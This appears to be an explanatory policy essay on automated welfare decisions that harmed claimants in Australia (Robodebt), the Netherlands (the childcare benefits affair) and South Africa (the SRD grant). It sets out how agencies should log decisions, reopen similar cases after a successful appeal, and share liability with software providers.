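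Robodebt compensation payments could have reduced people's current benefits if the government had counted them as income. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026) that exempts the payments from tax and income tests, and the government expects to pay people before the end of 2026 (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In August, the company that funded the class action went to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

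The refunds reached a much larger share of the people affected than the compensation did. The government knew from its own records whom it had charged and how much they had paid, but the compensation goes only to people who registered. Even if all 125,000 came from the 433,000 people with unlawful debts, more than 70% of that group will get no compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

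The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a learned model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The officials didn't know why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its indicators, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

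The model caused only part of the damage. Fraud teams also investigated all the customers of certain childcare agencies at once. When officials found a problem, such as a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Parents could owe tens of thousands of euros. If the authority also labelled their conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, it refused them a normal repayment plan.

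Individual appeals often failed because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman, two members of parliament, a lawyer for some of the parents, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws brought the affair to light. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had failed the parents, and the government resigned the next month.

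The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever the original debt. By 2025 around 70,000 parents had applied, and the state had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. It also cancelled victims' debts to public bodies and paid off many of their private debts, because families had borrowed or fallen behind on bills to repay the tax authority.

A flat sum is quick to calculate and spares people from proving every loss. But it gives too little to a family that lost its home, and such families had to claim more through a separate and much slower process. Parents also had to come forward themselves, although the tax authority had caused the problem and held the files.

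### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income, and it now pays R370 a month, or about US$23. People apply online. The social security agency checks their names against government records, such as tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. It also asks their banks whether more than R624 has come into their accounts that month.

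The bank check counts every deposit, whatever it was for. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) notes that the money could be a temporary loan or belong to someone else. If a man sends his sister R700 to buy medicine for their mother, she appears to have too much income for the grant.

Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in the public interest and submitted statements from people the system had excluded. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (High Court of South Africa, 2025), both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable. The judge found it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date. He ruled that "income" means money people receive regularly from work, business or investments. He also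 declared the bank check, the database check and the online-only rule unconstitutional.

Nobody has a firm count of the people wrongly refused. The claimants cited a 2021 research report suggesting that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. New rules in April 2022 cut approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, but they also lowered the income limit, so the drop doesn't measure wrongful refusals.

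Appeals against SRD grant decisions could not correct the errors because the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants' lawyer told the court there were a million appeals a month and 99% failed. An appeal that runs the same check on the same records will nearly always produce the same answer.

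The High Court's order would allow people to apply in person and to submit new evidence on appeal. It also directed the agency to produce a plan for paying approved applicants, because 10% to 15% of them went unpaid each month. But the order gives no back payment to people the system wrongly refused, and someone excluded for a year has lost R4,440.

Even the changes for future applicants have been delayed, because the government appealed and under South African law an appeal normally suspends the order. The government's lawyers argued that online checks prevent fraud and that staff could never process 15 million people a month by hand. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

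### Why simple rules still matter here

Robodebt did arithmetic, and the South African system matched records and compared deposits with a fixed limit. Only the Dutch authority used a model that had learned from past cases, but people had made and applied the authority's harshest rule.

These failures are still relevant because they had little to do with the type of software. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, observe that machines do exactly as instructed and can work on a scale no human could. An official who misunderstands casual work makes mistakes in one office, but Robodebt applied the same misunderstanding to hundreds of thousands of people before the government stopped it.

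A learned model makes the repair harder. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search for every debt that relied on averaging. A learned model may have no such rule to search for. Caetano and colleagues warn that machine-generated rules may be unreadable and so hard for auditors to challenge. An institution that uses such a model therefore has to keep better records than Australia needed.

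### From one successful challenge to every similar case

At the benefits agency, each decision should have a permanent record of the model version, the threshold, the rule and the gate conditions in force at the time. The record should also contain the data the model received and the source of each entry. When someone wins an appeal, an officer who had no part in the decision should find out why it went wrong and whether the same fault could have affected anyone else.

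| Fault | How to find similar cases | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A false record, such as wages matched by name alone | List every decision that relied on records matched in that way | The gate, which should also require a matching identity number |
| A bad rule, such as treating every deposit as income | List every decision in which the rule counted against someone | The rule |
| A faulty model version | Run the corrected version on the stored data and examine every case in which the recommendation changes | The model, and the trial that failed to catch the fault |
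| A rushed or untrained reviewer | Investigate a random sample of that reviewer's other approvals | Workload or training |

Rerunning a model after fixing a fault only produces a list of cases to examine. The old and new versions may give different results for reasons unrelated to the fault, and they may also share a mistake, so an official still has to look at the facts.

The woman's appeal revealed that the tax authority had matched wages by name. Suppose the agency searches the past six months and finds 240 other people whose payments it stopped on the same kind of evidence. It should restart all 240 payments at once and check afterwards. If the checks take two weeks and show that 180 people are entitled, the agency will have paid €72,000 to those 180 and €24,000 to the 60 who aren't. Spending an hour on each of the 240 cases costs €14,400 in total. If the 180 have gone without money for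 13 weeks on average, the agency owes them €468,000 in back payments.

That bill gives an agency a strong reason to pay the woman quietly and not look for other people it owes, much as the Australian government complied with individual tribunal rulings and carried on. The agency should therefore have to search for those people after every successful appeal and publish the result. It should write to the people it finds and pay them without making them apply, since it already has their details.

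It also needs to keep the records long enough. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would be far too short. Robodebt began in 2015, and the court approved the latest settlement 11 years later.

### Who pays when both are at fault

Suppose the provider's January update removed a check on identity numbers, and the agency installed the update without testing it. Both are at fault, and each will probably blame the other. The agency made the decisions, so it should pay the claimants in full straight away, without waiting to settle the dispute, and then recover the provider's share under their contract.

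Article 82 of the GDPR takes a similar approach to compensation. If several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful use of personal data, each is liable to the person for the whole amount, and one that pays in full can claim back the others' shares. The rule covers organisations that control the data or process it on another's behalf. A provider that only sells software and never handles the claimants' data may fall outside it, so recovering a share from that provider may depend on the contract.

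The provider shouldn't have to contribute to the back payments, because the agency would have owed that €468,000 if nothing had gone wrong. The two should share the costs the fault created. If the agency pays each of the 180 people €500 in compensation, this comes to €90,000. The investigation and about €2,300 in interest bring the total to roughly €107,000. If the provider and the agency are equally to blame, the provider owes the agency about €53,000.

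The agency may not get that much. If the contract caps the provider's liability at €30,000, the agency bears the other €77,000, although half the fault was the provider's. The agency should negotiate the cap before it buys the model, with the cost of reopening hundreds of cases in mind, because the provider has little reason to raise it afterwards.
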